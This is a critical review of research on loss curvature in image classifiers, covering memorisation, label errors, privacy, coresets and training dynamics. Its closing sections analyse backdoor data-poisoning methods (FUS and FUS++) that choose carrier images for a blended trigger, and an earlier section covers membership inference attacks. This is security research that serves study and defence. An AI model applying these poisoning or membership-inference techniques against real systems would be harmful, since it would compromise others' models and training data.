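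The last column is even harder to interpret. If the most memorised images all have similar memorisation scores, the list of those scores is almost constant. Its cosine with the list of curvature scores then depends mostly on how spread out the curvature scores are relative to their mean, and hardly on their order. With a standard deviation of half the mean, the cosine would be about 0.89 even if curvature ranked those 5,000 images at random.

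Other evidence also links curvature to memorisation. At every epoch of training on CIFAR-100, the 5,000 most memorised images had a higher average curvature than the training set as a whole. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* reports that Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) found a high correlation between curvature and memorisation. The link is probably real, but the cosines make it look stronger than they can establish, especially as Garg and colleagues chose their step size to maximise them.

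### Duplicates with conflicting labels

The match is worse without weight decay because curvature then picks out duplicate images with different labels. Among the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to such pairs, as did 45 of the top 100 on ImageNet. One photograph appears as both "girl" and "baby", and another, of a bottle with its opener, as both "red wine" and "corkscrew". Garg and colleagues believe they were the first to notice these conflicts. Curvature doesn't pick out duplicates that share a label, since the network has no conflicting labels to fit.

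Feldman and Zhang's scores miss most of these pairs. Garg and colleagues suggest that the networks used to compute the scores were not trained to complete memorisation, and that removing one copy while its duplicate stays in the data makes the score unreliable.

For exact copies with conflicting labels, the formula for the Hessian offers a simpler explanation. A network must give identical images the same output, so it minimises its loss on the pair by assigning a probability of about 0.5 to each label, where the softmax term in the Hessian is largest. The loss around other images becomes flatter as the network grows confident about them, particularly without weight decay, so the conflicting pairs stay at the top of the curvature ranking. Their memorisation scores reach only about 0.5, because the network predicts an image's given label about half the time when it trains on both copies and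 almost never when it trains only on the other copy.

If this is right, some of the highest curvature scores belong to images that the network cannot memorise. A network can fit different labels for two images that differ in only a few pixels, but only if its output changes from one label to the other over a tiny distance, which also produces high curvature.

### Finding wrong labels

Garg and colleagues also tested deliberately mislabelled images. They gave between 1% and 10% of the training images a random wrong label, trained a ResNet-18 on the full set and ranked all the images by average curvature. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for a random ranking.

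Curvature was compared with two other methods. Inconfidence is one minus the network's confidence. Confident Learning trains several networks by cross-validation and flags images whose labels disagree with the predictions of networks that weren't trained on those images.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Curvature | Confident Learning | Inconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
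| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 92.4% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 84.6% | 83.4% |

Curvature clearly performs better when errors are rare, but Confident Learning is slightly ahead on both CIFAR datasets at a 10% error rate. On CIFAR-10, curvature's score falls by 4.5 points as errors become more common, while Confident Learning's rises by one. This trend matters more than the small gap at 10%. Garg and colleagues recommend using curvature alongside other checks and don't claim that it is the best way to find wrong labels.

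Even with a high AUROC, finding the mislabelled images means checking many correctly labelled ones. With 1% of CIFAR-10 mislabelled, there are 500 mislabelled images and 49,500 correctly labelled ones. An AUROC of 97.4% then means that, on average, about 1,300 correctly labelled images rank above each mislabelled one.

Curvature detects wrong labels even though the local Hessian of a ReLU network doesn't depend on the label once the weights are fixed, probably because the network has trained on the wrong label. If an image of a frog is labelled "airplane", the network first classifies it as a frog and later has to move it across the decision boundary. On the way, the image passes through the region where curvature is highest. An average over all epochs includes this period, which a score from a single epoch could miss.

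### Theory: curvature, memorisation and privacy

Ravikumar and colleagues tried to explain the link mathematically. The idea behind their main theorem starts with a sample that has a close neighbour in the training set. A model trained without the sample still has a low loss at the neighbour. If the loss surface is nearly flat between the two, the loss at the sample is also low, so adding the sample to the training set makes little difference. A sample in a flat region should therefore need little memorisation.

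The theorem states that, with high probability,

memorisation ≤ (expected curvature) / L + c,

where L is the largest possible loss and the curvature is that of a model trained *without* the sample. The offset c is the same for every sample. With N training samples, it equals

c = [Nβ + (4N − 1)G + 2(N − 1)Δ + ρE‖α‖³/6] / L.

Here β limits how much the expected loss changes when one sample is removed, G is the gap between training loss and loss on new data, and Δ measures how far the model falls short of the best possible one. The length of α is the distance to the neighbour, and ρ limits how quickly the Hessian changes.

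Three of these terms grow with the size of the dataset. If N = 50,000 and the gap G is 1% of L, which would be a good result for an image classifier, the second term alone is about 2,000. A memorisation score can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't restrict it in this case.

Some of the assumptions are also doubtful for these networks. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, though Ravikumar and colleagues show how to replace L with 1 in that case. The slopes of a ReLU network jump at its kinks, so its Hessian doesn't change smoothly and no finite ρ exists. Ravikumar and colleagues also suggest that the last term vanishes if α follows a normal distribution centred on zero, but ‖α‖³ is never negative, so its average is positive unless α is always zero.

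The theorem was tested on 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks that Feldman and Zhang had trained. Each image's curvature was averaged over the networks, and the images were sorted into 50 bins by memorisation score. The *highest* curvature in each bin rose with memorisation score in close to a straight line, except at the ends, where correcting for the number of images in each bin improved the fit.

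But a test of the theorem should plot the lowest curvature in each bin, not the highest. If memorisation can't exceed curvature plus a constant, a heavily memorised image must have high curvature, so the theorem sets a minimum curvature for each bin but no maximum. One high-curvature image is enough to give a bin a high maximum, even if other heavily memorised images in it have almost no curvature. A further mismatch is that each network had trained on 70% of the data, so most of the networks in an image's average had seen that image.

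The same paper connects both quantities to differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one sample can affect the outcome of training. Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing a sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If p and q are the probabilities of classifying a sample correctly with and without it in the training set, then q ≥ e^(−ε)p, and the memorisation score p − q is at most 1 − e^(−ε). This proof is sound and needs none of the other assumptions. The bound is 0.63 at ε = 1 but 0.99995 at ε = 10, which is no restriction in practice. Ravikumar and colleagues trained 240 differentially private networks with ε from 1 to 50, and the 500 most memorised CIFAR-100 images scored well below the bound at every ε tested.

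The remaining theorem bounds the average curvature over samples by L(N + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)) plus another large offset, so it gives no information about which samples are flat. The experiments used ε from 5 to 100, a range over which 1 − e^(−ε) changes by less than 1%. The close fit between theory and data comes almost entirely from a separate curve, with its own parameters, that describes how the loss varies with ε.

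Sule and colleagues derived a related bound in 2026 that replaces several of these assumptions with others about how networks and optimisers behave. Their main term multiplies curvature by the square of the distance to the nearest training sample, a dependence that the earlier theorem leaves implicit, so an isolated sample could be heavily memorised despite modest curvature. Their offset still grows in proportion to N, and they call the bound a plausibility argument. One step of the proof also replaces the size of the Hessian with its square, which gives a valid upper bound only if the size is at least 1, so the proof as written doesn't cover the flattest samples.

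### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Garg and colleagues noticed that curvature could help. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of training images rises and then falls as the network grows confident about them, but the average curvature of validation images keeps rising. After long training, low curvature around an image is therefore a sign that the network was trained on it.

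Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy (2024), in *Curvature Clues*, asked what curvature means for unseen data. They derived an upper bound on how well anyone can tell training samples from test samples, based on the privacy guarantee and the size of the training set. *Curvature Clues* also presents a "black box" attack, meaning one that doesn't require access to the model's weights. This is possible in principle because an attacker who sees the output probabilities can compute the loss at x and at two points on either side of it, and

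[ℓ(x + hv) − 2ℓ(x) + ℓ(x − hv)] / h² ≈ vᵀHv

gives the curvature along v without any gradients. Sule and colleagues list curvature among the strongest signals for this kind of attack.

The result means that an image's curvature also depends on whether the network trained on it. The loss around the same photograph can be flat for a network that trained on it and sharply curved for one that didn't. The curvatures of two images are therefore comparable only if both images were in the training set or both were outside it.

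### Typical of the dataset

Garg and colleagues found that dark, low-contrast clothes tend to get high curvature scores in FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They interpret this as a bias in the dataset, because of which dark clothes may score high even though they aren't unusual in the real world. If that is right, low curvature marks images that are typical of the dataset, but not necessarily of real clothes.

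Simple arithmetic may explain some of this. Suppose that a network gives a picture the same output when every pixel value is halved. A given change in a pixel then affects the output twice as much in the darker picture, so the loss curves four times as much and Tr(H²) is 16 times as large. No real network ignores brightness completely, but any network that recognises dark clothes about as well as bright ones will tend to show this effect. A dark shirt could therefore have high curvature even if half the shirts in the dataset were dark.

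*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) provides a more controlled test by altering a few training images, keeping their labels, training a new network and measuring the change in average curvature. Its motivation is that people who sell training data may want their images to score as highly memorised, because buyers may pay more for them. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, untouched images averaged 0.09. Replacing ten images with pictures from another dataset raised the average for those ten by 0.20. Replacing ten images with their matrix pseudoinverses, which turns them into structured noise, raised it by 0.25.

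When the researchers did the same to a hundred images, the increase from the pseudoinverse fell to 0.08. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it fell from 0.35 to 0.14. A hundred strange images, unlike ten, begin to form a category of their own, and the network can learn what they share. This fits the idea that curvature depends on what else is in the dataset.

Other results from the same study fit less well. One attack searches pixel by pixel for colours that take the image as far as possible from the original. On CIFAR-10 this lowered average curvature by 0.05, to around half the value for ordinary photographs, even though the altered images are clearly atypical. The search probably pushes many pixels to extreme values and so increases contrast, which would be the opposite of what happened with the dark shirts. But the same attack raised curvature on MNIST, so contrast can't be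 the full explanation.

Curvature and memorisation also gave different rankings for two kinds of alteration. With a hundred altered CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, pictures from another dataset raised curvature by 0.14, while pseudoinverses raised it by 0.08. The memorisation score, estimated from 100 networks, rose by 0.02 for the pictures from another dataset and by 0.20 for the pseudoinverses.

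The study also altered images just enough to reach a classifier's decision boundary, where curvature is supposed to peak, yet their scores hardly changed. The images had to be made before the new network trained on them, so they lay on an earlier network's boundary and were equivalent to ordinary photographs with a little noise for the new one.

### Whole models and single samples

All of this concerns classifiers. Sule and colleagues (2026) tested whether curvature also tracks memorisation in diffusion models, where memorising means reproducing training images. They trained models on between 128 and 10,240 pictures, generated 10,000 images with each model, and counted a generated image as a copy if it was much closer to one training picture than to any other.

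The average curvature of the training images was a poor warning of copying by itself, because it started to rise before any copying began. Comparing it with the average curvature of held-out images worked better. On a set of celebrity faces, the two averages were close at first and diverged at about the point where copying began to increase rapidly. The validation loss kept falling, so it gave no warning. Sule and colleagues propose stopping training when the gap gets too wide, though they concede that on ImageNet the gap peaked only when copying was already widespread.

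Models copied far more when they had less training data. The ImageNet model trained on 128 pictures ended up copying almost every time, while the one trained on 1,024 peaked at 20% and the one trained on 2,048 at 0.6%. These figures come from the paper's appendix and conflict with its main text, according to which every model except the one trained on 4,096 pictures reached 100%.

The results were much weaker for individual pictures. When the model began copying training pictures, the ones it copied had higher curvature than the rest. But once it was reproducing every training picture, curvature didn't predict how often each one appeared.

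Sule and colleagues argue that the number of copies may be the wrong measure, and that a better one is how much a picture's presence in the training set changes the model's loss on it, which is closer to Feldman and Zhang's definition. They removed the ten most copied pictures from two ImageNet training sets, retrained the models and found that the curvature at those pictures roughly followed the change in loss for much of training. Late in training, curvature stopped following it and rose again, while the loss difference kept growing. The test included only pictures that the model had copied heavily, so it can't show whether curvature distinguishes them from those it rarely copied.

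## Whether low curvature means easy to learn

Garg and Roy suggested that γ "could be useful" as a metric of learnability, but didn't specify which sense they meant. A learnable image could be one that a network learns early in training, one that it never misclassifies after learning, or one that is useful to learn from, so that a network trained on it and a few others does well on new images.

These properties often go together but don't have to. A network learns the thousandth near-identical photograph of a truck immediately and never forgets it, but the photograph adds almost nothing to what the network learns from the other 999.

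### Learned early and never forgotten

The evidence that networks learn flat images early is mostly indirect. Garg and Roy tracked γ while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the peak near zero formed within 5 to 10 epochs. This would be expected if the peak consists of images the network already classifies confidently. But the histograms of γ show only how many images are flat at each epoch, not when the network learned each one.

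Other evidence links learning speed to memorisation. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) scores each image by the training iteration from which the network classifies it correctly until training ends. This learning time closely tracked Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimates, which in turn closely tracked scores computed by direct retraining for 150 random CIFAR-100 images. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues also observe in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* that networks tend to learn less memorised samples earlier.

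Curvature also rises with memorisation, but this doesn't show that networks learn flat images early, because two variables that both correlate with memorisation need not correlate with each other. If curvature has a correlation of 0.7 with memorisation, and memorisation has a correlation of 0.7 with learning time, the correlation between curvature and learning time could be anything from about −0.02 to 1.

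When curvature is averaged over training, part of the link between low curvature and easy learning follows from how the score is defined. If a sample's curvature were 1 until the network learned it and 0 afterwards, then over 200 epochs a sample learned at epoch 10 would average 0.05 and one learned at epoch 100 would average 0.5. The score would be the learning epoch divided by 200. Real curvature doesn't drop this cleanly, but an image that spends most of training in a flat region will still get a low average. A score computed only from the finished network doesn't have this built-in link.

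The usual measure of stability is the number of forgetting events, which Mariya Toneva and colleagues introduced in 2018. According to Garg and Roy's summary of that work, networks learn a large majority of samples early and never misclassify them again. These samples all have a count of zero, so the count can't rank them against each other, whereas curvature can. The flattest images plausibly belong to this majority, because an image far from the decision boundary is unlikely to cross it when the weights shift a little.

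The two measures can still disagree. A network might fit an odd image late, keep it to the end and so never forget it, even though the loss around it remains sharply curved. A raw count also gives zero to a sample that the network never learns at all. (Forgetting events of poisoned samples, which may carry a false label, come up with backdoor carriers.)

### Rival difficulty scores

Many other scores rank samples by difficulty, and several need fewer computing resources than curvature. *Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) works out the resources needed by more than a dozen methods that use such scores to choose training data. The table covers the main ones and some scores from other work. The last column lists what each needs beyond one ordinary training run.

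| Score | What it records | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | Changes from right to wrong | One counter per sample |
| Cumulative sample loss | Loss averaged over all epochs | Little or none |
| Area under the margin | The label's logit minus the highest other logit, summed over training | One running sum per sample |
| EL2N | Length of the error p − e_y early in training | Several short runs |
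| GraNd | Length of the gradient with respect to the weights, early in training | Several short runs and separate gradients for each sample |
| Average input gradient | Length of the gradient with respect to the pixels, averaged over epochs | One gradient per sample per epoch |
| γ | Gradient change after one adversarial step | Two gradients per sample, once |
| Averaged curvature | Squared gradient change along ten random directions, averaged over epochs | Eleven gradients per sample per epoch |
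| Consistency score | How often networks trained on random subsets without the sample get it right | Many full runs |

Computing a gradient with respect to the pixels takes about as much computation as a training step on the same image. Measuring curvature once, along ten directions, adds about 12% to the computation for a 90-epoch run. If curvature is measured at every epoch, the run takes about twelve times as much computation, so Garg and colleagues measured it only every fourth epoch on ImageNet. Even measuring at every epoch takes far less computation than training thousands of networks to estimate memorisation. Ravikumar and colleagues put the reduction at about three orders of magnitude in their 2024 theory paper.

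Cumulative sample loss is cheaper still. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, proposed it as a stand-in for memorisation and connected it mathematically with learning time. The formula, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives it, is

CSL(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(x),

where ℓₜ is the cross-entropy loss at epoch t. Training computes these losses anyway, so Ravikumar and colleagues describe the score as free, and as 10,000 times faster than methods that retrain networks. It is only free if one keeps the losses as training produces them. A fresh pass over the data at the end of each epoch would add about a third to the cost.

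The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) includes a still simpler score, called "cumulative binary training loss". Despite the name, its formula counts the epochs in which the network gets the sample right, so a high value means an easy sample. The scores also have different scales (*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*), so only their rankings can be compared.

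The one-dimensional classifier from earlier, with a weight of 2, shows where those rankings agree. When the probability q of the correct label is close to 1, the loss is about 1 − q, the gradient has size 2(1 − q), and the curvature is about 4(1 − q). The three scores therefore measure nearly the same thing among samples that a network classifies correctly and with confidence, except that curvature depends more heavily on the slopes of the logits. They differ on samples that the network gets wrong. Points with margins of −5 and 5 have the same local curvature, but the gradient has size 1.99 at the first and 0.013 at the second, and the loss is also much higher at the first. Averaging curvature over training largely removes this ambiguity if the network eventually learns the sample, but measuring it at a single early checkpoint doesn't.

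It is unclear, then, what curvature adds to the loss as a measure of difficulty. Ravikumar and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results using cumulative loss to find mislabelled samples and duplicates, two tasks previously used as evidence for curvature. The result for duplicates makes sense, because a network that splits its probability evenly between two conflicting labels has a loss of about 0.7 on each copy.

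The input gradient also seems to track difficulty. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient for an easy ImageNet image of a peacock falls early in training and stays low, while the gradient for an unusual one stays high for much longer. It also projects a network's internal representations of CIFAR-10 images onto a plane. The 10,000 images with the smallest average gradients lay near the centres of their classes, and the 10,000 with the largest lay at the edges, mixed with other classes. These results support the idea that typical images are easy to learn, but they concern the input gradient, a quantity related to curvature, rather than curvature itself.

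### Why curvature rises and then falls

When Garg and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images grew until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, and then declined. To see why, they trained a small network on points in a plane, where they could plot the decision boundary. They arranged the points in two interleaved spirals, one per class, with only 15 training points in each, and added noise to 30% of the training data to give the network something to memorise.

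Early in training, the boundary shifted until every point was on the correct side. It became complicated wherever points of opposite classes lay close together, and curvature rose. The loss was still above zero, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so further training lowered the loss by pushing the two logits further apart. The boundary hardly moved during this stage, but the softmax saturated, so curvature fell.

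The one-dimensional classifier behaves the same way if training only increases its weight w. For a sample at x with label +1, the curvature is w²q(1 − q). The table shows two samples as w increases, one well away from the boundary at x = 1 and one close to it at x = 0.25.

| Weight | Curvature at x = 1 | Curvature at x = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
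| 10 | 0.0045 | 7.0 |
| 40 | practically 0 | 0.073 |

Curvature peaks when the margin reaches about 2.4. The distant sample reaches that margin at a weight of 2.4, and the close sample only at 9.6, when the loss around the distant sample is already almost flat. Near the start, the two scores are practically equal, so they can't be used to identify the harder sample. At a weight of 10, they differ by a factor of about 1,500. At a weight of 40, the close sample, though harder, has a lower score than the distant one had at a weight of 1.

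A score from one checkpoint is therefore meaningful only relative to other samples' scores at the same checkpoint, and the choice of checkpoint matters. Garg and colleagues found that just before overfitting began, curvature from a single epoch matched memorisation scores as well as the running average did. After that the match got worse, especially without weight decay. Someone who can identify that moment could avoid most of the computation that averaging requires, but averaging works without identifying it.

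Softmax saturation may not be the only cause of such a peak. Sule and colleagues also report a local maximum in curvature during the training of a diffusion model, whose loss contains no softmax.

### Training on flat images alone

The most direct test of whether flat images are useful to learn from is the coreset method that Garg and Roy call SLo-Curves. It takes the images with the lowest γ in a trained network and trains a new network from scratch on those images alone. The new network's loss has a penalty for curvature:

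L(x) = ℓ(x) + λγ(x).

They tried seven values of λ from 0 to 50 and reported the best results. Coresets ranged from 1 to 100 images per class. The nine methods used for comparison included random selection, forgetting events, GraNd, and a method that picks images with a small margin between the top two classes.

On CIFAR-10, SLo-Curves gave the highest accuracy at 16 of the 19 coreset sizes and the second highest at the other three. It beat random choice by 1 to 9 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, it matched or beat every competing method up to 25 images per class. With larger coresets, it fell a few points behind the two strongest competing methods, though it still beat random choice by more than 3 points at 50 images per class.

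These results reflect both the choice of images and the penalty, which the rival methods didn't have. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the flat CIFAR-10 images beat random ones by only 2.3 points on average. With the penalty, and with various trained networks choosing the images, the average lead was 5.3 points, so the penalty may account for more than half of the advantage. Training on random images with the same penalty would show how much of this depends on flat images.

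Some evidence suggests that the penalty isn't the whole explanation. Coresets chosen with an untrained DenseNet-121 did worse than random ones. Garg and Roy suggest that the penalty forces the network towards a simple boundary, which only helps if the images suit one. Images chosen with an untrained network might not, and the Hessian formula gives a possible reason. An untrained network gives much the same probabilities for every image, so differences in curvature come mainly from how strongly the network responds to the pixels with its random weights. The images with the lowest curvature may then be dull or low in contrast rather than typical.

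After ten epochs of training, the DenseNet-121 had reached 84.7% accuracy and could already be used to select useful coresets. These performed about as well as coresets from the fully trained network, averaging 4.7 points above random choice, though they needed a stronger penalty. The two sets of coresets may not contain the same images, but their similar performance suggests that a useful group of easy images emerges early.

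### When easy images stop helping

Garg and Roy attribute the fading advantage in larger coresets to a limited supply of images with near-zero curvature. Another, more general explanation is that easy samples help most when data are scarce and hard samples help most when data are plentiful, as Ben Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022.

With little data, hard examples can badly mislead a classifier. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a vertical line, and a classifier with one example per class draws its boundary midway between the two examples, perpendicular to the line joining them. Typical examples at (−5, 1) and (5, −1) give a boundary that is 11° off. Hard examples at (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) have the same vertical scatter but give a boundary that is 63° off.

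Now suppose each class has many examples, at heights from −10 to 10. A line that separates the typical examples can still be up to 27° off, whereas one that separates the hard examples can be off by at most 3°. Adding more typical examples at the same distance from the boundary wouldn't lower the 27° limit. However, Sorscher and colleagues' rule is about the size of the starting dataset, while coreset tests keep different shares of a single dataset, so the rule applies to those tests only by analogy.

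Nagaraj and colleagues later tested the choice of images alone, since they trained every coreset without a curvature penalty. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet after training on random images, the images with the lowest curvature, or the images with the most forgetting events. Training on all the data gives 69.9%.

| Share of ImageNet kept | Images per class | Random | Lowest curvature | Most forgotten |
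|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | about 13 | 7.9% | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| 5% | about 63 | 39.8% | 40.1% | 44.9% |
| 10% | about 127 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | about 380 | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| 50% | about 634 | 64.1% | 64.8% | 63.2% |

Flat images are the best of the three up to 1%, and often-forgotten images do better from 5% to 30%, much as the rule predicts. At 10%, flat images are almost 5 points worse than random ones. The rule fits less well at 1%, where often-forgotten images beat random ones by nearly 5 points even though hard samples should hurt, and at 50%, where flat images are slightly ahead again.

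The CIFAR-100 results are less consistent. At 15 images per class, training on flat images gave 22.7% accuracy, against 16.6% for random ones. Flat images had no advantage at one or two images per class, and at 35 to 45 their accuracy was about 1 to 1.5 points lower than that of random images. The large lead at 15 may be partly luck, because accuracy fell to 22.0% when the flat coreset grew to 20 images per class.

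Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. The accuracies for random choice, forgetting and curvature match those in an earlier version of the study, *Finding the Muses* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025), to within 0.01 points. But the later version set aside 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images for validation, while the earlier one validated on the test set, so the group probably didn't rerun these methods on the reduced training data. The CIFAR-100 table also gives random choice and another method, Cal, identical standard deviations at all 14 sizes up to 10%, which looks like a copying error. Validating on the test set could have inflated the accuracy of the group's own method, but not that of curvature, which needs no validation data.

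That method ranks training images by how closely changes in their loss follow changes in the average validation loss for their class. It reached 53.8% accuracy with 10% of ImageNet, 7.4 points more than selecting flat images did. Nagaraj and colleagues also varied which CIFAR-100 images they used for validation. Using the most memorised images consistently produced worse coresets. The least memorised images generally worked better, but a mixture that kept the dataset's original proportions was the most reliable. Typical images evidently contain much of what a network needs to learn, but the test set also includes unusual images.

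Easy images may also be more useful for some purposes than for others. Ramesh and colleagues chose coresets with small average input gradients to train networks that are harder to fool. Accuracy on adversarially altered images was up to 7 points higher than with other coreset methods under ordinary training, and up to 5 points higher under adversarial training. They warn that this approach may reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

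## Low-curvature samples as carriers of a backdoor trigger

The claim that low-curvature samples make efficient carriers comes from a single research group. In 2022 the group proposed choosing carriers by tracking which poisoned samples a network forgets during training, and in October 2023 it added a curvature score. Most of its experiments are dirty-label attacks on small image classifiers. For example, the attacker blends a faint picture, such as a Hello Kitty drawing, into a photograph of a frog and labels the result "airplane".

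### Samples that the network keeps forgetting

In ordinary training, hard or often-forgotten samples tend to matter most for the decision boundary. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* whether the same is true of poisoned samples. A frog image poisoned to be classified as an airplane is forgotten when the network classifies it as an airplane at one point in training and as something else at the next. With 2,500 poisoned samples in CIFAR-10, VGG-16, a standard image network, never forgot 66% of them, forgot 17% once and forgot the other 17% at least twice.

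They then removed more and more of the poisoned samples, starting with the least forgotten, and measured the attack again. Its success rate barely changed until 40% of the samples were gone, fell slightly between 40% and 60%, and fell quickly after that. Removing samples at random weakened the attack from the start. The slight fall in the middle occurred even though the network had never forgotten any of the samples removed up to that point, so samples that are easy to learn evidently contribute something, but many of them seem redundant. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with the similar VGG-13 and also tried the reverse order. Removing the most forgotten samples first weakened the attack the most.

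As the number of poisoned samples grows, the network learns the trigger faster, and the number of samples it forgets more than once hardly rises. An attacker therefore can't simply poison every image and count the forgetting events. The Filtering and Updating Strategy (FUS) instead works in rounds. Each round trains a network on a small poisoned set, discards the samples the network forgot least, and replaces them with random new ones.

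When the attacker knew how the victim would train the network, FUS needed 47% to 75% as many poisoned samples as random selection to reach the same success rate. Xia and colleagues compared the best of 30 random selection runs with the best of three FUS runs, which took the same computing time, so the gain doesn't come from FUS having tried more sets of samples.

FUS is slow because every round trains a new network, and the 2023 version uses 15 rounds. Li and colleagues introduced curvature to shorten the search. Their method, FUS++, trains one network on a randomly poisoned dataset and uses it to score every candidate image by curvature. It then keeps only low-scoring images, draws the carriers from them and finishes with one round of FUS.

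### Curvature in the direction of the trigger

The score is

γₖ(x) = ‖g(x + k) − g(x)‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and k is the change that the trigger makes to the image. Li and colleagues write this as γ, the symbol that Garg and Roy used, and cite Garg and Roy's finding that low-curvature images are clean and centred. But the two scores measure different things, so this one needs its own name, trigger-direction curvature.

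The two steps are about the same length. A blended image is 85% original and 15% trigger picture, so each colour value moves 15% of the way towards the trigger's. For two unrelated photographs with values from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 0.05 per value and a total length of about 3, which is also the length of Garg and Roy's step. However, a photograph whose colours already resemble the trigger picture moves less, and may get a lower score for that reason alone.

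Garg and Roy move the image in an adversarial direction and use a network trained on clean data, whereas Li and colleagues add the trigger and use a network that already contains the backdoor. A faint cartoon over a frog only slightly changes a clean network's output, but it pushes a poisoned network's output strongly toward "airplane". Li and colleagues describe the trigger direction as the one with the highest curvature, but they report no measurement to support this.

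The evidence that low-curvature images are typical therefore may not carry over, because it comes from networks trained without a backdoor and from scores that use adversarial or random steps. (Nagaraj and colleagues, who compared flat coresets with others, also describe the score as using random steps.) Li and colleagues don't report how strongly their score correlates with Garg and Roy's.

The two rankings could agree, since a very clear image of a frog might resist both an adversarial step and a trigger, and so score low on both. They could also disagree, because a faint cartoon trigger is easier to see against a plain sky than in dense undergrowth. The trigger may therefore affect cluttered images least, and Garg and Roy's score tends to place those at the high end. Computing both scores for the same 50,000 images would show whether the rankings agree.

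### Which label the loss uses

The formula for trigger-direction curvature doesn't specify which label to use when computing the loss. The clean frog image is labeled "frog", and its poisoned copy is labeled "airplane". One could use either label for both gradients, or use each image's own label.

Suppose a poisoned network classifies images as either "frog" or "airplane". Let the margin be the frog logit minus the airplane logit, and let it change at a rate of 2 as the input changes. The clean photograph has a margin of 5, so the network classifies it as a frog with high confidence. The trigger lowers the margin to −5 if it works, but only to 3 if it fails. The table gives the resulting change in the gradient.

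| Label in the loss | Trigger works | Trigger fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Frog" for both images | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| "Airplane" for both images | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| "Frog" for the clean image, "airplane" for the triggered one | 0.03 | 1.92 |

In this example, using one label throughout gives the same score whichever label it is. The earlier formula for a finite step implies that the label matters only if the slopes of the logits change between the two images, and here they don't. In a real network they do, so the choice between "frog" and "airplane" would have some effect. Using a different label for each image reverses the ranking.

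Li and colleagues almost certainly used one label throughout. They derive the score from a product of the Hessian and a vector, which makes sense only if both gradients belong to the same loss function. Their data also fit this reading. The 500 samples that FUS selected, which are hard to learn as airplanes, had lower scores than 500 random ones. With a different label for each image, they should have had higher scores.

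If this is right, a low score mainly identifies images on which the trigger fails, although an image to which the network barely responds would also score low. There may be enough failures to fill the whole pool of 5,000 images. With 500 random carriers in CIFAR-10, the VGG-13 used for the search assigned 83.4% of triggered test images to the target class, so the trigger failed on about 17%. If it fails equally often on the 45,000 training images outside the target class, it fails on about 7,500 of them.

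This would also resolve the apparent conflict between favouring often-forgotten samples and favouring low-curvature ones. Low curvature in the trigger direction would be a sign that an image of a frog is hard to learn as an airplane, which is the task that matters to the attacker. Li and colleagues could check this by reporting how many images in the pool keep their original classification when the trigger is present.

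### The lowest, the highest and a random draw

The central experiment compares five ways of choosing 500 carriers from CIFAR-10, with five runs each. The 500 images with the lowest trigger-direction curvature produced a stronger backdoor than the 500 with the highest, as Li and colleagues had expected, but both sets did worse than 500 random images. Drawing 500 images at random from the 5,000 with the lowest curvature worked best, ahead of both random choice and FUS.

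The paper shows these results only in a chart, without exact numbers. In its other tests, the success rate with random carriers has a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs, so small gaps in the chart may be due to variation between runs.

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the pool. Success rose at first as the pool grew, then declined, and the method became equivalent to random choice when the pool was 90 times the number of carriers. For 500 carriers that is 45,000 images, or every image outside the target class. This implies that airplanes, the target class, weren't candidates, so they can't explain the poor result of the lowest 500. Had they been candidates, they could have filled that set, because a poisoned network classifies an airplane as an airplane with or without the trigger, which would have given them very low scores.

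In that section's heading, the paper describes low-curvature samples as efficient, which is too strong for these results. A low score is useful for excluding bad carriers but not for ranking the rest. If low curvature by itself made an image a good carrier, the 500 images with the lowest curvature would have worked best.

### Is diversity the reason?

Li and colleagues suggest that the 500 lowest-curvature samples do badly because they are too similar to one another. Drawing from a larger pool would then help by adding variety. This is plausible, but they don't measure diversity in either set.

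Alternatively, the lowest-scoring images may be poor carriers individually. Suppose each image contributed a fixed amount to the backdoor, regardless of the other carriers. To explain the results, the images ranked 501 to 5,000 would then have to be better than average and the lowest 500 worse. This could easily happen. If a busy photograph hides the trigger almost completely, its poisoned copy is practically a mislabelled frog image, and the network may memorise that image and learn little about the trigger.

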